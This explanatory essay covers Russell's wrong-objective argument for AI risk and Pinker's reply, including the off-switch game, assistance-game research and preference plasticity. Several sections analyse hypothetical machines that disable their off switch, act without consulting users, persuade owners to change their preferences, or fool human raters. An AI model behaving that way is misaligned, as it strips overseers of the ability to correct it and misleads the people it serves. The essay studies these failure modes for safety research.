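# Stuart Russell's wrong-objective argument for AI risk and Steven Pinker's reply

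## The two debaters and the question between them

The wrong-objective argument is one of the main arguments for treating advanced artificial intelligence as dangerous. It holds that a machine far more capable than people could do enormous damage by competently pursuing a goal that its makers stated badly, even if it had no malice, consciousness or desire for power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a leading advocate of the argument within AI research. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks it describes a machine that nobody sensible would build. They debated it in a podcast on 15 June 2020. *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations...* (2020) is the edited transcript from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of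 permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, came up only after an hour and ten minutes and took up the remaining forty minutes.

Russell owes much of his standing in the field to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading introductory textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. So when he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers on keeping control of machines smarter than people, his reputation mattered almost as much as his reasoning. The blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the book important partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Russell told Pinker that he bore some responsibility for the approach he was attacking, because the first three editions of his textbook taught it.

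Pinker is an experimental psychologist who studies language, visual cognition and social relations, and is known to the public for books such as *The Language Instinct* and *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, he and several collaborators argued that the neural networks of the time, forerunners of today's, could not properly form even the past tense of a verb without some processing of symbols. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls AI an existence proof that knowledge, reasoning and purpose require no soul, only information, computation and control. He doubts that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, but he takes it for granted that a machine can be intelligent.

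Russell has a practical reason for wanting an account of AI risk without a villain. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that novels and films have turned a general unease about clever machines into stories of machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. He considers that vanishingly unlikely, and useless as a warning because an engineer who wanted to prevent it would have nothing to work on. But people choose a machine's objective, so they can choose it wrongly, and researchers can study how to choose better. Russell also tells journalists that he won't talk to them about autonomous weapons if they illustrate the article with a Terminator, because readers then treat the whole subject as science fiction.

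### Five terms

An *objective* is what people build or train a machine to achieve, often written as a score to maximize. A navigation app may score each route by how soon it gets the driver home. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions with the highest score, as a chess program does when it compares thousands of possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Russell uses "superoptimizer" to mean an optimizer that is far more capable than people and acts in the real world instead of on a game board.

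Russell uses the term *standard model* for the usual way of building AI, in which people fix the objective and the machine optimizes it. Cruise control is a simple example. The engineer defines a cost, such as the squared gap between the actual speed *v* and the chosen speed *v\**, or (*v* − *v\**)², and the controller adjusts the throttle to keep this cost small. The controller doesn't check whether the chosen speed is wise. Russell finds the same pattern well beyond AI, in the cost functions of control theory and the loss functions of statistics. Neither field offers much guidance on where these functions should come from.

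A *misspecified objective* omits or misstates something its makers care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, an article about Russell's research, Conn (2016) imagines a household robot told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner. The owner has forgotten to buy meat but has a cat. The robot's instructions cover nutrition but not the owner's affection for the cat, so the robot, working as designed, cooks the cat.

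*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human motives or feelings to something that may not have them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start. This is harmless with cars, but Bostrom worries that people will guess at an advanced AI's behavior in the same way, by asking what they would want in its place. When Russell and Pinker talk about what a machine "wants", the word is best read as shorthand for whatever its objective scores highly.

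### An idea older than Russell

"I don't think I invented these risks," Russell told Pinker. He explained that a sabbatical lasting two years had given him time to consider where AI was heading and to catch up on what outsiders had already written about it.

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing worried in general terms that machines might come to outthink people, and mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), described a specific mechanism. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the view that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. It cites a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. Such machines also work faster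 than people can follow. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may therefore go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, if generals train a machine on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, it may find a policy that wins on points even though the nation is lost.

Wiener compared this to tales in which magic carries out requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell's favorite example is King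 Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then lost his food, drink and relatives that way.

Wiener attached a condition to that sentence that is easily lost when it is quoted. His warning applies to a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with once it is running. A machine with the wrong purpose is only a nuisance if its owner can stop it in time, and much of the later dispute between Russell and Pinker is about whether people could. Wiener also had the fear that Pinker mocks. The same article compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. Russell kept Wiener's example of the broom that follows orders literally, but dropped the comparison to slaves.

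The best-known modern version is the paperclip thought experiment in Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. It converts the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom chose a goal so arbitrary that no human would hold it in order to challenge the assumption that a very intelligent machine must have recognizably human aims. He did not intend it as a forecast, and he added that a superintelligence could just as well have serving humanity as its top goal, with no desire to rebel.

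Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the AI's lack of malice in a line quoted in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014): "The AI does not love you, nor does it hate you". He adds in the same sentence that human bodies are made of atoms that the machine can use for something else. Russell knew this literature by 2009, when the third edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky's work on the subject. In 2014 Russell stated the argument in his own words, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, reposted his statement as a description of its own position.

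Russell applied the argument to his own profession. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) dates his thesis to 2014, when it came to him in Paris on the way to a choir rehearsal. Wiener and Bostrom had described a mistake that the makers of some future machine might commit, but Russell located the mistake in the standard model, the definition of success that AI researchers already used and that he had helped to teach them.

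The exchange with Pinker also goes back to 2014. On 14 November of that year, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that talk of a coming superior machine was a religion expressed in technical terms, and that it distracted people from the physical devices that do the harm, whoever or whatever steers them. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words. In his comment, Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Russell replied some days later, in effect, that a badly chosen objective was enough to cause trouble without any such psychology. Pinker returned to the subject in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and again in his 2019 essay. Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, and the podcast followed eight months later.

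### The premise they share

Early in the podcast, before he and Russell began to disagree, Pinker brought up David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Pinker took Hume to mean that reasoning can find the way to a goal but cannot supply the goal, not that people should be impulsive. What someone wants and how to get it are therefore, in Pinker's phrase, "two logically independent questions".

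Russell traced the same thought to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends: a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The concepts of probability and utility later made this account more exact, but it still took ends as given. The theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s starts with an agent's existing preferences and requires only that they be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails this test, because he will keep paying a little to swap one for another and get poorer each time. The theory allows horrible preferences if they are consistent. Pinker observed that it also allows preferences that include other people's happiness, so it does not tell anyone to be selfish.

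The modern name for the idea is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as independent axes, so that in principle nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Pinker told Russell that the name was just a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume, which is nearly right. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's, with "intelligence" in place of "reason" and "final goals" in place of "morality". This makes it harder to refute. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on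 a Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

Pinker added the qualification that reason alone supplies no moral goals, but he said it takes little to get from reason to morality. Anyone whose interests depend on how others treat him has to persuade them, and he cannot persuade them that only his interests count merely because he is himself. This pushes people toward something like the Golden Rule. Neither man mentioned that this argument may not apply to machines. It works on beings who need the cooperation of others, and the machine in Russell's argument may be powerful enough to do without it.

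Both men accepted that goals come separately from intelligence, but they drew different conclusions. Pinker concluded that a machine need not want power. Making a system smarter does not give it a wish to dominate, and he saw "no reason" why a system that people design for some purpose should have that wish. Russell concluded that a machine need not want what we want, because making it smarter does not give it human values either. Someone has to put them there, and Russell said of any list of values that people might write down: "We are inevitably going to leave things out."

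Both conclusions could be true of the same machine, one with no interest in ruling people or in their welfare. Neither settles how dangerous that machine would be, because the orthogonality thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine goals that respect human beings would be easy in practice. Pinker assumes that competent designers give their products many goals and test them before handing over control. Russell assumes that powerful optimizers tend to push whatever their designers forgot to an extreme. He also holds, as MIRI had already objected to Pinker in 2014, that control over people and resources is useful for almost any goal, so a machine that did not value power for its own sake might still seek it.

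## Russell's case: a capable machine with the wrong objective

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) is a reply to Lanier, and its title recalls a famous mistake. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell complained that AI researchers, too, seldom ask what will happen if they succeed. His concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". He meant decisions whose expected outcome scores well on a utility function, a formula, presumably supplied by a human designer, that gives every outcome a number.

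As he has developed it since, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People build AI systems to optimize fixed objectives.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective they fix will leave something out.
3. A stronger optimizer finds more extreme solutions, which sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out if that raises the score.
4. So the more competent the machine, the more damage the same error does.

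Each step of Russell's argument removes the need for some trait that films give to dangerous machines. The first removes ambition and consciousness, because the objective comes from outside the machine. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from *Human Compatible* that IEEE Spectrum printed in October 2019, Russell points out that reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, accept any reward signal, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that the danger does not require a consciousness that generates its own objectives, since the dangerous objectives will be those "that we ourselves have inserted".

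A perfectly obedient machine can still have the wrong objective, because the people who instruct it leave out things they value. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said that lists of human values usually cover things people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They omit the color of the sky because nobody is thinking of changing it, though many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. He guessed that an objective with a thousand terms would still lack another million. These figures are rhetorical, and he has no proof that a complete list is impossible. But it is hard to see how anyone could check that a list was complete, since people act on values they cannot state. Russell compares this to speech, where we all hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" but few of us could write down the acoustic rule.

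The step about extreme solutions doesn't assume that the machine hates people or is stupid. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it might well understand, but writes that the problems "are none of its concern". If the best plan for achieving its objective causes trouble for people, the objective must have omitted something they value, and the machine's scoring doesn't count that trouble against the plan.

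Russell's argument depends on the machine's competence, not on any love of power. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the risk to deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because its effects may be unpredictable and irreversible. A bad objective would be a problem even if the machine didn't seek power, but it would be harder to correct if the machine sought power as a means to its task.

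### The variables nobody counts

Russell's argument depends mostly on the claim about extreme solutions, which he supports with a mathematical observation. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote in 2014, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The *n* variables are all the things the machine can alter, and the *k* variables are the ones its makers remembered to include in the objective. The objective gives no value to anything else, so if using up a little of an omitted resource raises the score slightly, the optimizer keeps using it until it reaches some physical limit.

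A small example shows how this turns from a benefit into a harm. Suppose a town has ten units of land and lets a machine decide how to use them. Let *x* be the land for housing and *y* the land for parks, so that *x* + *y* = 10. The machine's objective counts only housing. The residents' welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so they value both, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

| Housing *x* (counted) | Parks *y* (not counted) | Machine's score | True welfare |
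|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The town begins with two units of housing. As the machine adds more, welfare rises at first and peaks at an even split, *x* = 5. By *x* = 8 the residents are no better off than at the start, although the score has quadrupled. At *x* = 10 they are as badly off as if the town had no housing at all. A weaker machine with the same objective, able to move only three units, would have stopped at the best possible point, and its owners would have had every reason to trust the objective.

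Suppose the residents add parks to the machine's objective, but the land has a third use, *z*, the town's reservoir, which nobody thought to mention. True welfare is now √*x* + √*y* + √*z*. Before the machine arrives, the town has two units of housing, four of parks and four of reservoir, for a welfare of 5.41. A machine that counts only housing would use all the land for housing, and welfare would fall to 3.16. With the objective √*x* + √*y*, the machine gives five units each to housing and parks and none to the reservoir, and welfare is 4.47. This is better than counting only housing, but the residents are still worse off than before they switched the machine on.

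In this arithmetic, the town loses about a sixth of its welfare when it loses the reservoir. A real town without water would lose far more, because the square root understates the loss of something people cannot live without. Whether the harm amounts to a catastrophe therefore depends on what the objective omits. The harm also depends on housing, parks and the reservoir competing for the same ten units. If parks needed no land, the machine would gain nothing by removing them and would leave them alone. Russell allowed for such cases in 2014 by writing "often". He told Pinker that optimizers do this kind of harm "under fairly general algebraic conditions", so the strength of his case depends a good deal on how general those conditions are. Pinker also argued that real machines have many goals. Russell replied that the goals, however many there are, together rank possible futures, and that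 this ranking can still leave something out.

### Curing cancer as a test case

The best-known illustration in *Human Compatible* is a superhuman machine that people ask to cure cancer. It gives people tumors so that it can experiment on them. The reasoning is the same as with the land. The objective is progress toward a cure, which is faster with more experimental subjects. It doesn't include the subjects' health or consent, so the machine uses as many people as it can get.

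Russell meant this example as a test of an objective, though Pinker took it as a scare story about what might really happen. Russell told Pinker that curing cancer sounds like a perfectly good goal, but that strange results follow if it is the *only* goal given to a superoptimizer. He said the example shows that "we are not very good at judging the consequences of seemingly innocuous goals". He compared it to a nuclear engineer asking what would happen if the molten sodium in a reactor's pipes touched the water on the turbine side. The engineer asks so that nobody builds a reactor in which the two liquids can meet, not to forecast an explosion.

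Russell's other comparison was with moral philosophy. G. E. Moore objected to the theory that the right decision is the one that maximizes pleasure, and nobody accuses him of naivety for considering such a simple theory. People can examine proposed objectives for machines in the same way. Someone suggests telling the machine to make everyone happy, and someone else points out that it could do this with drugs. The first person then has to work out what "happy" means, if it means more than activity in the brain's pleasure center.

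On this reading, the cancer example rules out only one objective, "cure cancer" and nothing else, which few people would defend. Many such failures would be some evidence that every objective fails, but not proof. Russell tried to shift the burden of proof by inviting Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper, so that Bostrom and others could look for ways it would go wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the task is easy, but a weaker one to someone who expects careful engineers to manage it despite the difficulty.

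### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell granted that adding terms to the objective can reduce the risk, but he called the whole approach "a completely broken way to design AI systems". His remedy is to give up the first premise and stop building machines with fixed objectives. Quanta Magazine quotes the three principles he proposes instead. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Behavior here includes commands and requests, what people choose not to do, and the objects and institutions they have made.

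Russell thinks a machine should learn what people want without coming to want the same things. In his example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should conclude that the owner wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. The owner would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long than to just make coffee as usual while it watches. Russell and his colleagues therefore describe the situation as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share the same payoff but only the person knows what determines it. They first called this "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". It is "inverse" because the machine has to infer rewards from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behavior.

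AI researchers had long studied uncertainty about facts but had mostly ignored uncertainty about objectives, for a good reason. If an outcome could be worth either +40 or −60 and a machine has no way to find out which, it may as well use the average, and it will then behave exactly like a machine whose fixed objective is that average. Uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only if the machine can learn more about it while operating, for example from a person's decision to switch it off.

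### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action on a person's behalf. It can act at once and bypass human control, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth *U*, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot aims to maximize the person's payoff.

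Suppose the action is to book an expensive hotel room, a case that Quanta Magazine also uses. The robot thinks the booking is worth +40 to its owner with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3. If it simply books the room, the expected value is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−60) = 28 − 18 = 10.

If it waits, an owner who knows what she wants will approve the good booking and veto the bad one, so the expected value is

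0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

Waiting is better by 18, which is the expected loss that the veto prevents. The robot leaves the switch alone because doing so gives a higher expected score on its only objective, not because it is fond of its owner or respects authority.

The general result has the same form. With a rational owner, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

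where E stands for the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. This quantity is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a standard theorem in decision theory, which states that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The owner's choice gives the robot free information about whether its plan is a good one.

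If the robot is certain that the booking is worth +40, acting and waiting are both worth 40, so it gains nothing from the switch. If it sees any chance that the owner will veto a good plan by mistake, it has a reason to bypass her. A machine built on the standard model has a fixed objective and is certain of it by design, so it can treat a human veto only as an obstacle.

The robot must also treat the veto as evidence about its plan. If it believed its owner would switch it off half the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth only 5, and it would do better to disable the switch. In an earlier proposal for shutdown, Nate Soares and colleagues adjust the utility function to make the machine indifferent to being off. In the off-switch game, the robot instead prefers to leave the decision to a person because it expects her to prevent its mistakes.

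### Owners who make mistakes or lack information

The calculation assumes a rational owner, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without one. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car already has its instructions and the toddler cannot judge whether it is following them.

In the hotel example, suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 28 − 46*e*, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than about 39 percent of the time. But if the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the booking is good, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 1.5 percent of the time. A robot that learns its owner's preferences will therefore defer to her less and less. This is harmless if its confidence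 is justified, but people most need the off switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

A robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use, so making it permanently doubtful does not solve the problem. *The Off-Switch Game* reports that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so human oversight reduces a machine's usefulness more as its work becomes more complicated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality must be finely balanced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result. The robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but when her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even that uncertainty may not be enough.

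The owner in the original game also knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell as a co-author, dropped this assumption because a powerful AI might well know a great deal that people don't. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are as follows:

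| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is possible, and to agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code can do little harm, and asks only about the newer code. So even with a perfectly rational user and an assistant whose objective is identical to hers, the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without giving her a chance to use the off switch.

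This result is less sinister than it sounds, since the user benefits, but it undermines the idea that a machine acting only in our interests will always leave us in control. Garber and colleagues also found that natural remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, can make the assistant defer less. They found that an assistant can always defer to a rational person who has all the information it has, and need never defer to a person who has no information that it lacks. The second case is the troubling one for superhuman machines, although a person would normally have some information about her own preferences that the machine lacked.

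Other published objections concern the remaining assumptions. According to Garber and colleagues, Carey questioned in 2018 whether the robot's payoff would match the human's exactly, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if asking for human feedback does not lower the payoff. In the hotel example, a robot would stop asking if an interruption lowered its owner's payoff by more than 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that the off switch in their game is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

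The problem of omitted values can also return because someone has to give the machine its starting beliefs about what people might want and its assumptions about how their behavior reveals it. If those beliefs rule out the possibility that anyone cares about the color of the sky, no amount of observation will teach the machine otherwise. Russell includes a condition of this kind in his 2022 essay, where he claims that a robot playing an assistance game is never worse for people than no robot, given certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs. He also warns that people often act against their preferences. A machine that watched a chess game and assumed both players were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. Still, this problem is easier than the original one, because the designer no longer has to specify what people value, only to avoid ruling out the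 truth and to model human error reasonably well.

### Preferences that a machine can change

Russell raised another difficulty without prompting from Pinker. Right after describing his proposal in the podcast, he said that it "also has failure modes" and named the plasticity of human preferences, meaning that they change with experience. A machine that has to satisfy people's preferences can change the world to fit them, but it may also be able to change the preferences. Suppose the hotel robot could persuade its owner to like expensive rooms, so that a booking worth −60 to her became worth +40. The booking would then be worth 40 in every case. Asking her permission is worth only 28, so a robot that scored itself by her *new* preferences would choose persuasion.

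In his earlier essay, Russell answered briefly that the machine gains nothing by giving a person a different reward function if the rules require it to maximize her *original* one. That blocks the hotel robot, but someone must decide which preferences are the original ones. People are not born with their adult preferences, and they acquire them partly by absorbing the values of those around them. *If We Succeed* asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Fixing any one date would mean treating every later change of mind as an error, including changes that come from education or growing up.

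Russell doesn't think a machine could avoid influencing people, since anything it does will have some effect on what they want. The question is which influences are acceptable, and he told Pinker, "We don't know the answer to that." He has suggested that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. Many people, for example, would accept being persuaded by good arguments but not being worn down by repetition. The suggestion is sensible but incomplete, because a machine that can alter people's tastes can presumably alter their views on persuasion too.

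Russell recognizes that the problem is older than AI, comparing it to propaganda that shapes people to suit those in power. On this point he is closest to Lanier, who complained in 2014 that nobody can tell where measurement ends and manipulation begins in a recommendation engine, because its users' choices already reflect its earlier suggestions. The same problem arises whenever an assistant learns from human behavior that it has helped to shape.

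### The research in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that earlier experiments involved small grids and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons, usually with ten or fewer possibilities for what the human might want. They say the method did not spread because making good decisions while tracking many possible objectives takes an enormous amount of computation, and because the machine also needs an accurate model of how people behave.

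The team, which included Russell, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft. A player has a particular house in mind, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help build it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed completely at first. The researchers think it learned early that placing a block was usually a mistake, so it settled on doing almost nothing. In their own method, a neural network predicts what the person will do and which actions will earn reward, and a search procedure like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan ahead.

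In tests with a simulated player, the new assistant built about 27 percent of the house. The player needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed about 80 percent of the plan, up from 71 percent for the player alone. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant responded to corrections as Russell had hoped. Once, when it had built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

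The Minecraft experiment is good evidence that a machine can work with an enormous range of possible objectives, which many researchers had thought impractical. It is weaker evidence on the questions where Russell and Pinker disagree. A Minecraft player works from an exact plan and does not change it in response to the assistant, and the experiment gave the assistant no reason to resist being switched off.

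Laidlaw and colleagues propose that assistance games could eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a model can earn good ratings by fooling the raters and has little reason to ask what a user really wants. In an assistance game, the model's reward would depend on whether it had actually helped. But in 2025 they still described RLHF and its variants as the dominant approach and assistance games as "poorly studied", so the field had not yet widely taken up Russell's alternative.

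*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. The aim is a machine that neither blocks its off switch nor tries to have it pressed, and that does useful work in the meantime. According to the paper, this requires incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. An ordinary utility function permits neither, so on this account the hotel robot's uncertainty about a single ordinary utility function would not be enough.

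*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, provides the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for assistance games that people and machines play repeatedly. In each round, the person acts on a preference, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference. Over many rounds, the pair's average payoff is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for a large class of problems widely believed to be hard.

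The guarantee depends on two assumptions that matter for Russell's program. The first is that the assistant learns its payoff after every round, although Russell had argued in his earlier essay that people may be unable to put an accurate number on how well a machine has served them. The second is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences can change between rounds but not in response to what the assistant has done. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond in this way, so its guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what people want.

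## Pinker's case: intelligence is not dominance, and sensible design has many goals

Assistance games would replace a machine that optimizes one fixed objective and ignores everything else. Pinker doubts that anybody would build such a machine or put it in charge of anything that mattered. He has argued this in nearly the same words since his 2014 comment on Lanier's essay. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he divided stories of AI catastrophe into two kinds. In one, the machine has a will to power and drives us extinct, as we did the dodo. In the other, which he considers more common, it harms us as collateral damage while pursuing a goal we gave it. He thinks the will-to-power story confuses intelligence with dominance and the collateral-damage story is self-refuting.

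*We're told to fear robots*, which Pinker adapted from *Enlightenment Now* for Popular Science in 2018, presents collateral damage as a newer fear than evil robots. He says the doomsayers moved from Frankenstein to the genie with three wishes once evil robots began to seem too kitschy. That history is doubtful, because Wiener cited the monkey's paw in 1960, as Pinker's own 2019 essay acknowledges. But the distinction between the two fears is useful, because Russell defends only the one about collateral damage.

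### Dominance and natural selection

In a 2014 comment that MIRI quoted and answered, Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. He and Russell agree that intelligence supplies no goals, so such a wish would have to come from somewhere else. In people it came from natural selection. Animals that got more food and mates than their rivals left more descendants, so the human brain evolved both to solve problems and to want to beat rivals. Because the most intelligent species we know has both traits, we easily mistake them for one. Pinker blamed history's despots and serial killers on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". A machine designed by people has no ancestors that fought over mates, so he sees no reason to expect it to have such circuits.

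Pinker's best comparison is with jets, which fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. Eagles hunt because they are predators, and flying better would not make a machine a predator. He suggests that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, also found it telling that so few prophets imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

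Pinker's point about evolution is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will want to rule us because it is clever, but it doesn't show that nothing else could lead a machine to seek control. MIRI's example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would have a use for every computer on Earth and a reason to remove people who might interrupt it. The point about evolution doesn't address this argument, which Pinker rejects separately with counterexamples about an iPhone and a bee.

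Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker who feared a will to dominance, and called the idea a straw man. He was right about the arguments, but less so about the illustrations used with them. Wiener had compared machines to Greek slaves who came to rule their masters. Earlier in the podcast, Russell had spoken of humans outcompeting chimpanzees, and of Iraqi commanders in the first Gulf War who were paralyzed because the American army made decisions faster than they could respond. Pinker objected, correctly, that such comparisons assume smarter systems will be in competition with us. Russell can use them to show who would win a conflict, but he needs the misspecified objective to explain why there would be one.

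A malicious person could also give a machine destructive goals on purpose, which fits neither of Pinker's two stories. Pinker considered this in 2015 and thought it unlikely because several conditions would all have to hold. The person would need a thirst for pointless mass murder, technical brilliance, a loyal, competent and perfectly secret team, and a good deal of luck. Pinker did not consider the possibility that the machine could supply the brilliance and do the team's work, which would leave fewer conditions to meet.

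### The machine nobody would build

In the version that Popular Science printed, Pinker argues that the collateral-damage story assumes humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but dim enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. His examples include an AI that maintains the water level behind a dam by flooding a town, and one that learned about happiness from photographs of smiling faces and covers the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. He says he isn't making these up. He told Russell that he had at first taken some of these scenarios for spoofs, and that human bodies are "a pretty crummy source of iron" for paperclips.

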